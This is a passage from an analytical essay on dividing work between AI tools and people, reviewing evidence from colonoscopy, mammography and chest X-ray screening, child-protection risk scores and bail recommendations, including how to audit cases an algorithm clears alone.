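Clinicians may also get worse at unaided cases over the months in which they use a machine. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. The tool marked possible growths on the screen and was on some days and off others, on a random schedule.

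The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

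The doctors may have become less attentive when the tool was off, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in a comment republished by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this increase in workload might explain the result. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

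Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, more than on AI-free days but fewer than before the tool was introduced. Both rates could have fallen because the patients or the pace of work changed, or because doctors lost enough skill to outweigh the tool's help. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

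A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The measure was the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
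|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range, although the two studies used different measures. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. Their colonoscopies in that phase also came an average of 17 months after those in the first, and the practice they gained in between could hide a loss of skill.

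Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once the AI is gone. In that case it would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of ability, but it could still continue at a hospital that keeps using the AI.

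There is also some evidence that AI helps people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who had learned with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors.

All these studies concern assisted decisions, in which the doctor examined every patient and the AI only marked the screen. They are therefore evidence mainly against assistance, and against mixed arrangements in which clinicians see the AI's output on some cases and work alone on others. Under complete separation, clinicians never see the AI's output on their own cases, so they have less opportunity to start relying on it.

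Separation could also erode skill through lack of practice. In the X-ray example, the clinician goes from reading 1,000 images to reading 300 and no longer sees the easy ones. A trainee who rarely sees a normal chest may find it harder to learn what an abnormal one looks like. The colonoscopy studies cannot show whether this happens, because the doctors kept examining patients of every kind.

### Errors on the cases the machine keeps

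In the Serengeti data, the routing rule deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 photographs to people, and the program labelled 97.8 per cent of the rest correctly. That still left about 3,300 wrong labels on photographs that no person would look at. The rule sent people only about 550 of the program's errors, or one in seven. Bondi and colleagues could count the errors it missed because volunteers had already labelled every photograph.

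When a hospital leaves some images to the machine alone, it has no such labels for them and no second reading to compare with the machine's. The hospital may learn of a missed tumour only when the patient develops symptoms, perhaps years later and under another hospital's care.

Hospitals discover false alarms much sooner than misses, because a flagged patient has another scan or a biopsy. Their records will therefore contain most of the machine's false alarms and few of its misses. Anyone who judges the machine by those records may conclude that it flags too many images and let it clear more of them.

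The rule can also send the wrong cases to the machine. Suppose a program clears every image with an estimated probability of disease below 1 per cent, but is overconfident, so that its estimated odds are the square of the true odds. When it estimates odds of 1 to 99, the true odds are about 1 to 10, so it clears images with up to a 9 per cent chance of disease.

A change in the patients can have a similar effect even if the program was well calibrated initially. Suppose 2 per cent of patients had the disease when the hospital set the threshold, and the program then moves, with the same threshold, to a clinic where 10 per cent have it. If healthy images and diseased images each look as they did before, the true odds of disease for every image are about 5.4 times the program's stated odds. An image with a stated probability of 1 per cent has a true probability of about 5 per cent. If 1 in 1,000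 cleared images showed disease at the hospital, about 1 in 185 does at the clinic.

New patients may also differ from those in the training data. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, point out that the program can then do badly, and the rule that should defer these cases to a person can fail too, because it was trained on too few of them. They propose a separate detector that compares each new case with the training data and sends unusual ones to a person, on the assumption that people adapt better to new situations.

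Such a detector could catch a child's X-ray sent to a program trained on adults. It would not help with the clinic where the disease is five times as common, because each image there looks like the ones the program was trained on. Somebody has to check the program's answers to discover that problem.

### How many cleared cases to re-read

A hospital can do this by having clinicians re-read a random sample of the images the machine has cleared. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 cleared images shows a disease the machine missed. If a clinician re-reads n of them and recognises every miss, the chance of finding at least one is

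1 − 0.999ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance, n must be at least 2,995. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the miss rate, which gives 3,000. The clinician will probably not recognise every miss, however, since these are images that have already fooled a program. The table also shows the numbers for a clinician who recognises three quarters of them:

| Chance of finding at least one miss | Clinician recognises all misses | Clinician recognises 75% |
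|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,609 | 2,146 |
| 90% | 2,302 | 3,069 |
| 95% | 2,995 | 3,993 |

Suppose the hospital in the X-ray example handles 1,000 images a week and the machine clears 700. Re-reading a tenth of those takes a little over three of the roughly 33 hours that routing saves each week. At that pace, the hospital needs 43 weeks to re-read 2,995 images. By then the machine will have cleared about 30,000 images and missed disease in about 30. On average, the audit would find three of these, and the other 27 patients would have gone home with a clean result.

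Sampling is therefore a rough way to estimate the machine's miss rate, not a way to protect individual patients. If the audit finds no misses in 2,995 images, and the clinician would have recognised any, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If it finds one, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 540 to 1 in 118,000. The hospital would need to re-read roughly 9,000 images to reliably distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000.

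The clinician will also raise false alarms. If they wrongly suspect disease in 5 per cent of healthy images, a sample of 2,995 produces about 150 false alarms along with the three real misses. The hospital needs some way to tell the two apart, such as a panel of specialists or a further scan.

Re-reading more of the images that score close to the machine's threshold would find ordinary misses faster. But the machine may also be wrong about images that score far from it, so some of the sample should stay random. The hospital should start a new count whenever the program or the patients change, because earlier results are weak evidence of the new miss rate.

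When clinicians audit a pile of images that they know the machine has cleared, they are looking for something very rare, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare (the prevalence effect). The hospital could avoid this by mixing the audit images, unmarked, into the clinicians' list of deferred cases. Clinicians would then also read some ordinary images, which may help them keep their skills.

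## Breast, chest and eye screening in practice

Screening suits routing better than most medical work does, because nearly everyone screened is healthy and the doctor is usually looking for one disease. Screening services have tried arrangements ranging from a program that reports some images alone to one that advises radiologists on every image. In the best-tested arrangement, from a Swedish trial of breast screening, a radiologist read every mammogram and the program was used only to decide whether a second radiologist should read it too. The evidence for letting a program decide alone is weaker, and much of it comes from old images.

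### How MASAI divided the reading

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether one radiologist using an AI program could read most of them as well as two. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

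*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which a program called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. It added an extra flag to the highest-scoring 1 per cent, and radiologists were told to call those women back for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

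In MASAI, the program's score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, but only the radiologists could clear a woman or call her back. They had the program's assistance with every decision in the AI group, except on the few mammograms it failed to score.

The radiologists knew the risk score before they read the image, but turned on the marks only after a first reading without them. Lång and colleagues showed the score early on purpose. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms if they knew a mammogram was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers if they knew it was high-risk. The Swedish team was trying to use a kind of influence that Banerjee and colleagues treat as a danger.

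### What the trial found

Most of the figures below come from two reports on the whole trial: *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
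|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would count as no worse if it led to at most 20 per cent more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. AI-supported reading narrowly met the criterion because the upper end of the interval was below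 20 per cent, but the lower observed rate could be due to chance.

Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so the sensitivities are 338 out of 420 and 262 out of 355. The difference comes mainly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening in the AI group, which had only about 11 fewer interval cancers.

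Random assignment should have given the two groups roughly the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 65 more in the AI group. Some of these were probably cancers that the control group's next screening round would find. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have troubled the woman. Finding such a cancer raises the measured sensitivity without helping anyone. If all 65 were overdiagnosed, excluding them would lower the AI group's sensitivity to 273 out of 355, or 77 per cent. That is still higher than the control group's sensitivity, but the gap would be less than half as large.

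The types of cancer give mixed evidence on whether the extra cancers in the AI group were early finds. Hernström and colleagues report that the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers (early growths that have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so), but 12 more high-grade ones. It also had 53 more invasive cancers, of which 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. Of the interval cancers, 38 were larger than 20 mm in the AI group, against 48 in the comparison group. If the extra cancers were early finds, the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers in the next screening round.

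The radiologists in MASAI did better with a program than pairs of radiologists did without one, whereas those in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gained nothing on average from using one. Several features of MASAI may explain the difference. Its program, Transpara, showed where it had found something, so a radiologist could check the spot instead of interpreting a bare probability. The radiologists were also looking for only one disease, and they learned what further tests showed in the women they had called back.

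Practice with this feedback may have helped over time. Screening found 20 per cent more cancers in the AI group in the analysis of the first 80,000 women, and 29 per cent more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the program and came to trust it more. But the interval for the earlier figure ran from no difference to 50 per cent more, so the rise could also be due to chance.

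MASAI cannot show which part of the arrangement helped, because women in the AI group received all the parts together. Using fewer readers is unlikely to have increased detection by itself, because Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The scores and marks seem to have more than made up for any cancers missed by using fewer readers. The trial also cannot show complementarity, because it had no group in which the program decided alone.

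### The time saved

The radiologists made 48,444 fewer readings in the AI group, a reduction of 44 per cent. Nearly all the reduction comes from dropping the second reading of mammograms that scored below 10. Difficult cases went to a consensus meeting of two radiologists about equally often in both groups, so the work didn't just shift to those meetings.

Lång and colleagues counted readings but did not measure how long they took. At their assumed rate of 50 mammograms an hour per radiologist, the saving would be about 970 hours over the whole trial. The real saving could be smaller if radiologists read more slowly when they have marks to check or no colleague to catch their mistakes.

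### What the scores suggest about a machine working alone

Lång and colleagues also published the number of cancers at each level of risk, for the 39,690 women in the first analysis whose mammograms received a score:

| Risk score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

These counts give a rough idea of what would happen if the program cleared everyone with a score of 7 or less. Radiologists would do another 30,464 fewer readings, bringing their total to about 81 per cent below the control group's. Up to six of the 244 cancers found at screening, or 2.5 per cent, would be missed. The number might be lower, because radiologists also called some women back for symptoms such as a lump, and a service could keep doing that.

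At 50 mammograms an hour, a radiologist would spend about 100 hours on low-risk mammograms for each cancer found. Reading them lowers the system loss only if γ is below about 0.0002, meaning that one reading adds less than a five-thousandth of the loss from a missed cancer. Many people would still think that finding a cancer justifies 100 hours of reading, but a service with too few radiologists has to consider what else they could do with the time.

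The program was much less suited to recalling women on its own. It flagged 490 mammograms as extra high risk. Radiologists were told to recall all of these women except the obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have sent another 301 women for tests and raised the AI group's total recalls by about a third. Some of the 301 may have had a cancer that appeared later, but most probably did not.

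### Leaving low-risk mammograms to the program

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, put each of 31,301 women's examinations through two reading strategies, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, published by ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara. One was standard double reading. In the other, no radiologist read the examinations that Transpara classed as low-risk, a step MASAI did not take, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations under the AI strategy.

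The trial's abstract, reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer (2026), reports a 63.6 per cent reduction in the radiologists' workload. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Call-backs also rose by 14.8 per cent, and the trial did not show that this increase stayed within its preset limit.

When the program decides alone, it can only clear women, so the extra call-backs must come from the examinations that radiologists read with AI support. The increase occurred only in ordinary digital mammography, where the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers and called back 13 more women per 1,000 screened. That is about eight extra call-backs for each extra cancer, compared with roughly one in MASAI. In tomosynthesis, which builds up a layered image of the breast, detection and call-backs stayed stable while the workload fell by 65.5 per cent.

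The double design also protected the women, because radiologists read every low-risk examination under the standard strategy and nobody depended on the program alone. Those readings also let the researchers count cancers that the program would have missed.

Moshina and colleagues applied a commercial program to 30,724 old tomosynthesis examinations from Norway, as Yao and Chae (2026) describe in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. If radiologists had read only the examinations that the program rated high-risk, they would have had about 70 per cent less to read and would have missed 2.7 per cent of the cancers found at screening, close to the 2.5 per cent estimated from the MASAI scores. However, both estimates assume that radiologists would read the examinations left to them just as they did before.

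### The program as one of two readers

A program can also replace one of the two radiologists. In 2023 AuntMinnie reported on a Swedish study led by Karin Dembrower, in which a program plus one radiologist performed about as well as two radiologists, and so did the program alone. Replacing one radiologist also reduced false alarms. The radiologist and the program read the images independently, so the program's answer could not influence the radiologist at that stage.

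Hernström and colleagues, discussing the study, report that mammograms above a certain risk threshold went to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists could see the program's output. The program could therefore clear a woman on its own, but people still decided whether to call her back.

The UK government announced a much larger trial in February 2025, with nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, to test whether one radiologist with AI can do the work of two. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 12 German sites that used an AI system between 2021 and 2023, in a programme that still had two radiologists read every mammogram independently.

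### CoDoC, a learned rule tested on old cases

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) learns from the radiologists' own record which cases they read well, which none of these services does. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. It uses past cases to learn whether an existing program or the clinicians are more reliable at each of the program's scores, without using the image itself. Unlike the routing rule of Agarwal and colleagues, it never gives a case to a clinician assisted by AI, so it is a clear example of separation of responsibilities.

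Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on records from British breast screening, where two readers usually assessed each case and disagreements went to arbitration. CoDoC would have produced 25 per cent fewer false alarms for the same number of missed cancers, with 66 per cent less work for clinicians. For tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5 to 15 per cent with three of five commercial programs. It had no comparable advantage with the other two, so a hospital would have to test CoDoC with its own program.

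These are good results for routing, but clinicians never worked with CoDoC in the study. The study used answers they gave when reading every case, so the results may not hold when they read only the cases CoDoC defers to them.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

One product is already authorised in Europe to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the report when it finds nothing abnormal and leaves every other image to a radiologist. *Oxipit*, published by the medical imaging company Sectra, describes ChestLink as the first autonomous system for chest X-rays with a CE mark in class IIb, a medium-to-high risk class of medical device, and dates its launch to 2022. Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026.

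AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* reports Oxipit's claim that its ChestLink program had processed more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites, with 99 per cent sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors. In a Finnish study of 9,579 primary care X-rays, summarised by Oxipit, sensitivity was 99.8 per cent and specificity 36.4 per cent. Since 4,644 of the images were normal, the program would have cleared about 1,700, or 18 per cent of the total, including about ten with some abnormality. Oxipit says the program missed no critical findings.

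Researchers in Denmark tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* (Morton, 2023) reports that ChestLink could remove up to 28 per cent of normal X-rays from radiologists' work. ChestLink cleared 130 of the 1,529, or 8.5 per cent, according to the counts in a later review, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026). The review's table mistakenly gives 28 per cent as the share of all images rather than of normal ones, which overstates the saving more than threefold.

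The review covers 11 studies of similar programs. Five of them, including the Danish one, show how much performance can vary between systems of the same kind. The shares cleared and the miss rates in the last column are calculated from the review's counts.

| Patients | Abnormal images the program caught | Share of all images cleared | Cleared images that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 96.2% | 71.5% | 1 in 1,250 |
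| General population, India | 66.7% | 99.8% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Several patient groups, England | 99.4% | 39.3% | 1 in 130 |
| Hospital patients, Singapore | 97.6% | 28.6% | 1 in 20 |
| Hospital patients, Denmark | 99.1% | 8.5% | 1 in 13 |

The Indian program missed a third of the abnormal images, yet only one cleared image in 1,000 was abnormal, because only 3 in 1,000 of all the images were. ChestLink missed less than 1 per cent of abnormal images in Denmark, but one cleared image in 13 was abnormal, because 72 per cent of the patients had some abnormality. A hospital that looks only at sensitivity, or only at errors among cleared images, could therefore be badly misled. It also needs to know how serious the misses are, since "abnormal" can mean anything from an old scar to a tumour.

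Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such programs are ready for clinical practice, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Only two of the 11 studies were prospective, and the larger of those was their own, from Moscow. It reports no false alarms among 575,549 images. That would mean 45 per cent of people in a general screening population had an abnormal chest X-ray, although the review gives a usual range of 1 to 20 per cent. Perhaps the study treated every flagged image as abnormal, which would make false alarms impossible.

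RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* reports that, in a second Danish study, a commercial program used outside its approved purpose made critical misses no more often than radiologists did. Louis Plesner, the lead researcher, said the program could have reported more than 20 per cent of all the X-rays on its own (Medical Xpress, 2024). He wanted a prospective test before hospitals adopted it widely.

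Britain does not yet allow AI to report normal chest X-rays autonomously, because the law requires a person to sign off each report, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts*, studied a program in use at two English hospital trusts. Despite the title, the trusts used it as decision support, so the 20 per cent reduction in X-rays to report is an estimate of what autonomous use could achieve.

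Nash and colleagues raise another difficulty, which better image analysis would not solve. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. A program given only the image could describe it correctly and still falsely reassure the patient's doctor. Nash and colleagues propose letting doctors request a radiologist's review of any X-ray the program has reported.

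### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and treatment works best before the patient notices any damage. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, an autonomous program that examines photographs of the retina taken in an ordinary clinic. The result is an instruction either to send the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in a year, and no doctor has to read the photographs.

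The trial behind this decision, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018), enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. The program detected 87.2 per cent of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of the others. It missed about one in eight patients who should have seen a specialist, a much higher miss rate than ChestLink's.

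That may still be acceptable, because a patient who has the eye test during a visit to a family doctor might otherwise have had no eye examination that year, whereas ChestLink takes over images that a radiologist would otherwise read. A test that catches seven cases in eight is a clear gain for that patient, but could be a loss for someone who would have gone to a specialist anyway. The benefit therefore depends on who takes the test, which accuracy figures alone do not show.

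### Assisted and unaided comparisons

The studies with a human comparison all used clinicians working without AI:

| Arrangement | Cases the program may settle alone | Compared with | Reduction in clinicians' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | None | Unaided pairs of radiologists | 44% |
| AITIC | Low-risk mammograms | Unaided pairs of radiologists | 64% |
| Dembrower's study, program alone | Mammograms below a risk threshold | Unaided pairs of radiologists | Not comparable |
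| CoDoC, breast screening | Cases at scores where its record is better | Unaided clinicians and the program alone | 66%, estimated from old cases |
| Autonomous chest X-ray reports, second Danish study | X-rays it classes as normal | Unaided radiologists | Over 20%, estimated from old cases |
| IDx-DR | All usable retinal photographs | Specialist grading of the patients' eyes, not clinicians in practice | Depends on who would have examined the patient |

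None of these studies compared a program alone with an assisted clinician on the same cases, which is the comparison needed to address the dispute over separation. Low-risk mammograms would be well suited to it. A trial could leave half of them to the program and give the other half to one radiologist who sees the score. The trial would have to be very large, though, because at the rate in MASAI, 100,000 low-risk mammograms in the radiologists' half would contain only about 20 cancers for them to find.

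## Human correction and accountability in child protection, courts and medicine

Banerjee and colleagues want to keep a person who might catch a program's mistake and a person who answers for the result. A screening service that lets the program clear people alone gives up both. However, a clinician who approves whatever appears on the screen corrects nothing, and one who takes the blame for a program they could not check is only nominally responsible. Some of the best evidence from real cases comes from child protection and the courts, where officials use risk scores but make the final decision themselves.

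### Call workers and a faulty risk score

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, which a tool calculates from administrative records. The score reflects how likely the children in a report are to be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score for any child is 18 or more, the tool marks the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

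The county later discovered that some database queries were wrongly returning zero, so the tool could treat a family with a long record as having none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this glitch to study what people do when a score is wrong. It compared the scores the workers had seen with scores recalculated from the correct data. Most were the same or close, but some differed enough to change whether an investigation was mandatory.

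| Reports | Share that workers investigated |
|---|---|
| All those marked mandatory | 66% |
| Those marked mandatory only because of a wrong score | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was right or too high | about 30% |

Workers seem to have recognised many of the families whose risk the tool had underestimated. Reports whose investigation should have been mandatory were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the workers saw, even if the removal score was more than 12 points too low. The investigators' later decisions support the workers' judgement. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those with an underestimated score led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

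Workers were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high. They investigated 57 per cent of the reports that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with about 45 per cent of all reports. These families may have had higher than average risk scores even with the right data, so the gap doesn't show how many needless investigations the glitch caused.

The comparison also uses the tool's own corrected score as the standard, so it shows that workers could compensate for faulty data, but not that they would notice when the tool gave a family the wrong score despite correct data.

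De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they heard the call themselves and could open the records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned the job without the tool, and people hired later might not do as well. The tool gave no explanation for its scores. If it had displayed the data behind them, the workers might have spotted the glitch, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

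### Two randomised trials in child protection

The Allegheny study was retrospective, but *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a risk score, and they did so in at least 73 per cent of those decisions.

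Children in the group with the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. The teams investigated more of the children who were at greater risk of harm and fewer of those in better health, but they did not investigate high-scoring families more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score measured how much danger a child was in, while the teams also considered whether a visit would reduce that danger. Judging by the teams' notes, the score seems to have drawn their attention to information it did not contain, such as recent changes in the family.

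The law did not allow a trial group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated its results in two ways. Both estimates suggest that teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. If so, these teams, unlike the physicians who used language models, achieved complementarity, and probably synergy as well. However, only the comparison with unaided teams was randomised.

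Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo's *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score arranged more foster care and services for the children with the highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Here the score seems to have helped because supervisors acted on it more directly.

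Neither trial found that the score widened racial disparities. In a follow-up to the Allegheny study, Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found that racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller when workers decided with the tool than they would have been had the tool decided alone.

### One judge with and without a recommendation

When police arrest someone in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release the person on a promise to return to court or to require cash bail. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from a randomised trial there. In about half of the cases, the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses a person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one.

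Researchers can't directly count the judge's errors in such a trial, because when the judge sets bail, nobody learns what the person would have done without it. They can still compare errors between the two groups, because random assignment means that about the same share of people in each would have stayed out of trouble if released. If the groups are the same size and the judge correctly releases ten fewer people in one, the judge must have set unnecessary bail for about ten more people in that group.

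The algorithm's errors are harder to estimate because it never decided alone. The difficulty comes from cases in which the judge set bail but the algorithm would have released the person, which made up about 9 per cent of the cases without a recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the algorithm's best and worst possible results for these cases.

The judge did about equally well with and without the algorithm's recommendation, and the algorithm alone did worst. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from 70 to 76 per cent but did not change the error rate. Either way, the judge set cash bail for about a quarter of people, while the algorithm would have set it for more than a third. The algorithm would have imposed more unnecessary bail without clearly preventing more crimes or missed court dates. Llama 3, given the same information about each person, was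 also too harsh.

How the judge compares with the algorithm depends partly on how bad each type of error is. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better if one unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.63 times as bad as one wrong release. For violent crime, the judge was better even if unnecessary bail is only 0.35 times as bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data clearly favoured the algorithm. The result also depends partly on where the county set the threshold for recommending bail, and a more lenient threshold might have narrowed the gap.

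They also looked for the best routing rule, which determines when the algorithm's decision replaces the judge's. The rule they found did this only for people with very high risk scores, and it lowered the error rate for new crimes by just 0.4 percentage points on a worst-case estimate. Showing the judge the recommendation only in similarly extreme cases would have lowered it by about 1 point, also a small gain.

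The Harvard Gazette (2024) notes that a single judge held all the hearings, so another judge might use the recommendation better or worse. The version Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2025 still relies on interim data. But *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, also concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

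### What carries over to diagnosis

The clearest lesson for hospitals is that people correct a machine more easily when they can see the evidence for themselves. If a program receives the wrong patient's history or an outdated blood test, a doctor who opens the record could notice, much as the call workers did. But when a program misreads a subtle shadow, the radiologist has the same image and may misread it for the same reason.

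Doctors may also rely on a machine more than judges and social workers do. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns tasks such as diagnosis, where the answer could in principle be known now. Research on people who ignore algorithms mostly concerns predictions of future behavior. The call workers' willingness to overrule a score is therefore weak evidence that radiologists would overrule a label, and the experiments with wrong mammography suggestions are more relevant.

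The Dane County judge was also more accurate than the algorithm, while many of the physicians in the language-model experiments were less accurate than the model. A human veto does less damage when the human is more accurate than the program. The bail trial therefore gives no reason to expect that a clinician would improve on a program that reads a particular kind of image more accurately than the clinician does.

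The trial by Grimon and Mills probably applies better to treatment than to reading images. Deciding whether to operate on a frail patient, unlike checking an X-ray for a pneumothorax, requires judging what would help the patient. A doctor may know things about that patient's wishes and circumstances that a risk score leaves out.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that research mostly contradicts this assumption.

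An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official approve each output without considering it. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Green cites studies in which American judges overrode recommendations to release people and were harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's advice can make people more likely to trust it when it is wrong. Agencies tend to adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions, which is harder than making them.

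Green's second objection is that these rules make bad algorithms acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

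Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation. By the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the people who chose the system were more responsible than the officers who used it.

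Green wants agencies to publish evidence that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. He does not conclude that algorithms should decide alone. If nobody trusts an algorithm without a person to correct it, he says, the agency should improve it or stop using it. In a hospital, this argument would count equally against a badly tested routing system and a badly tested assistant.

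### The value of a check on a single case

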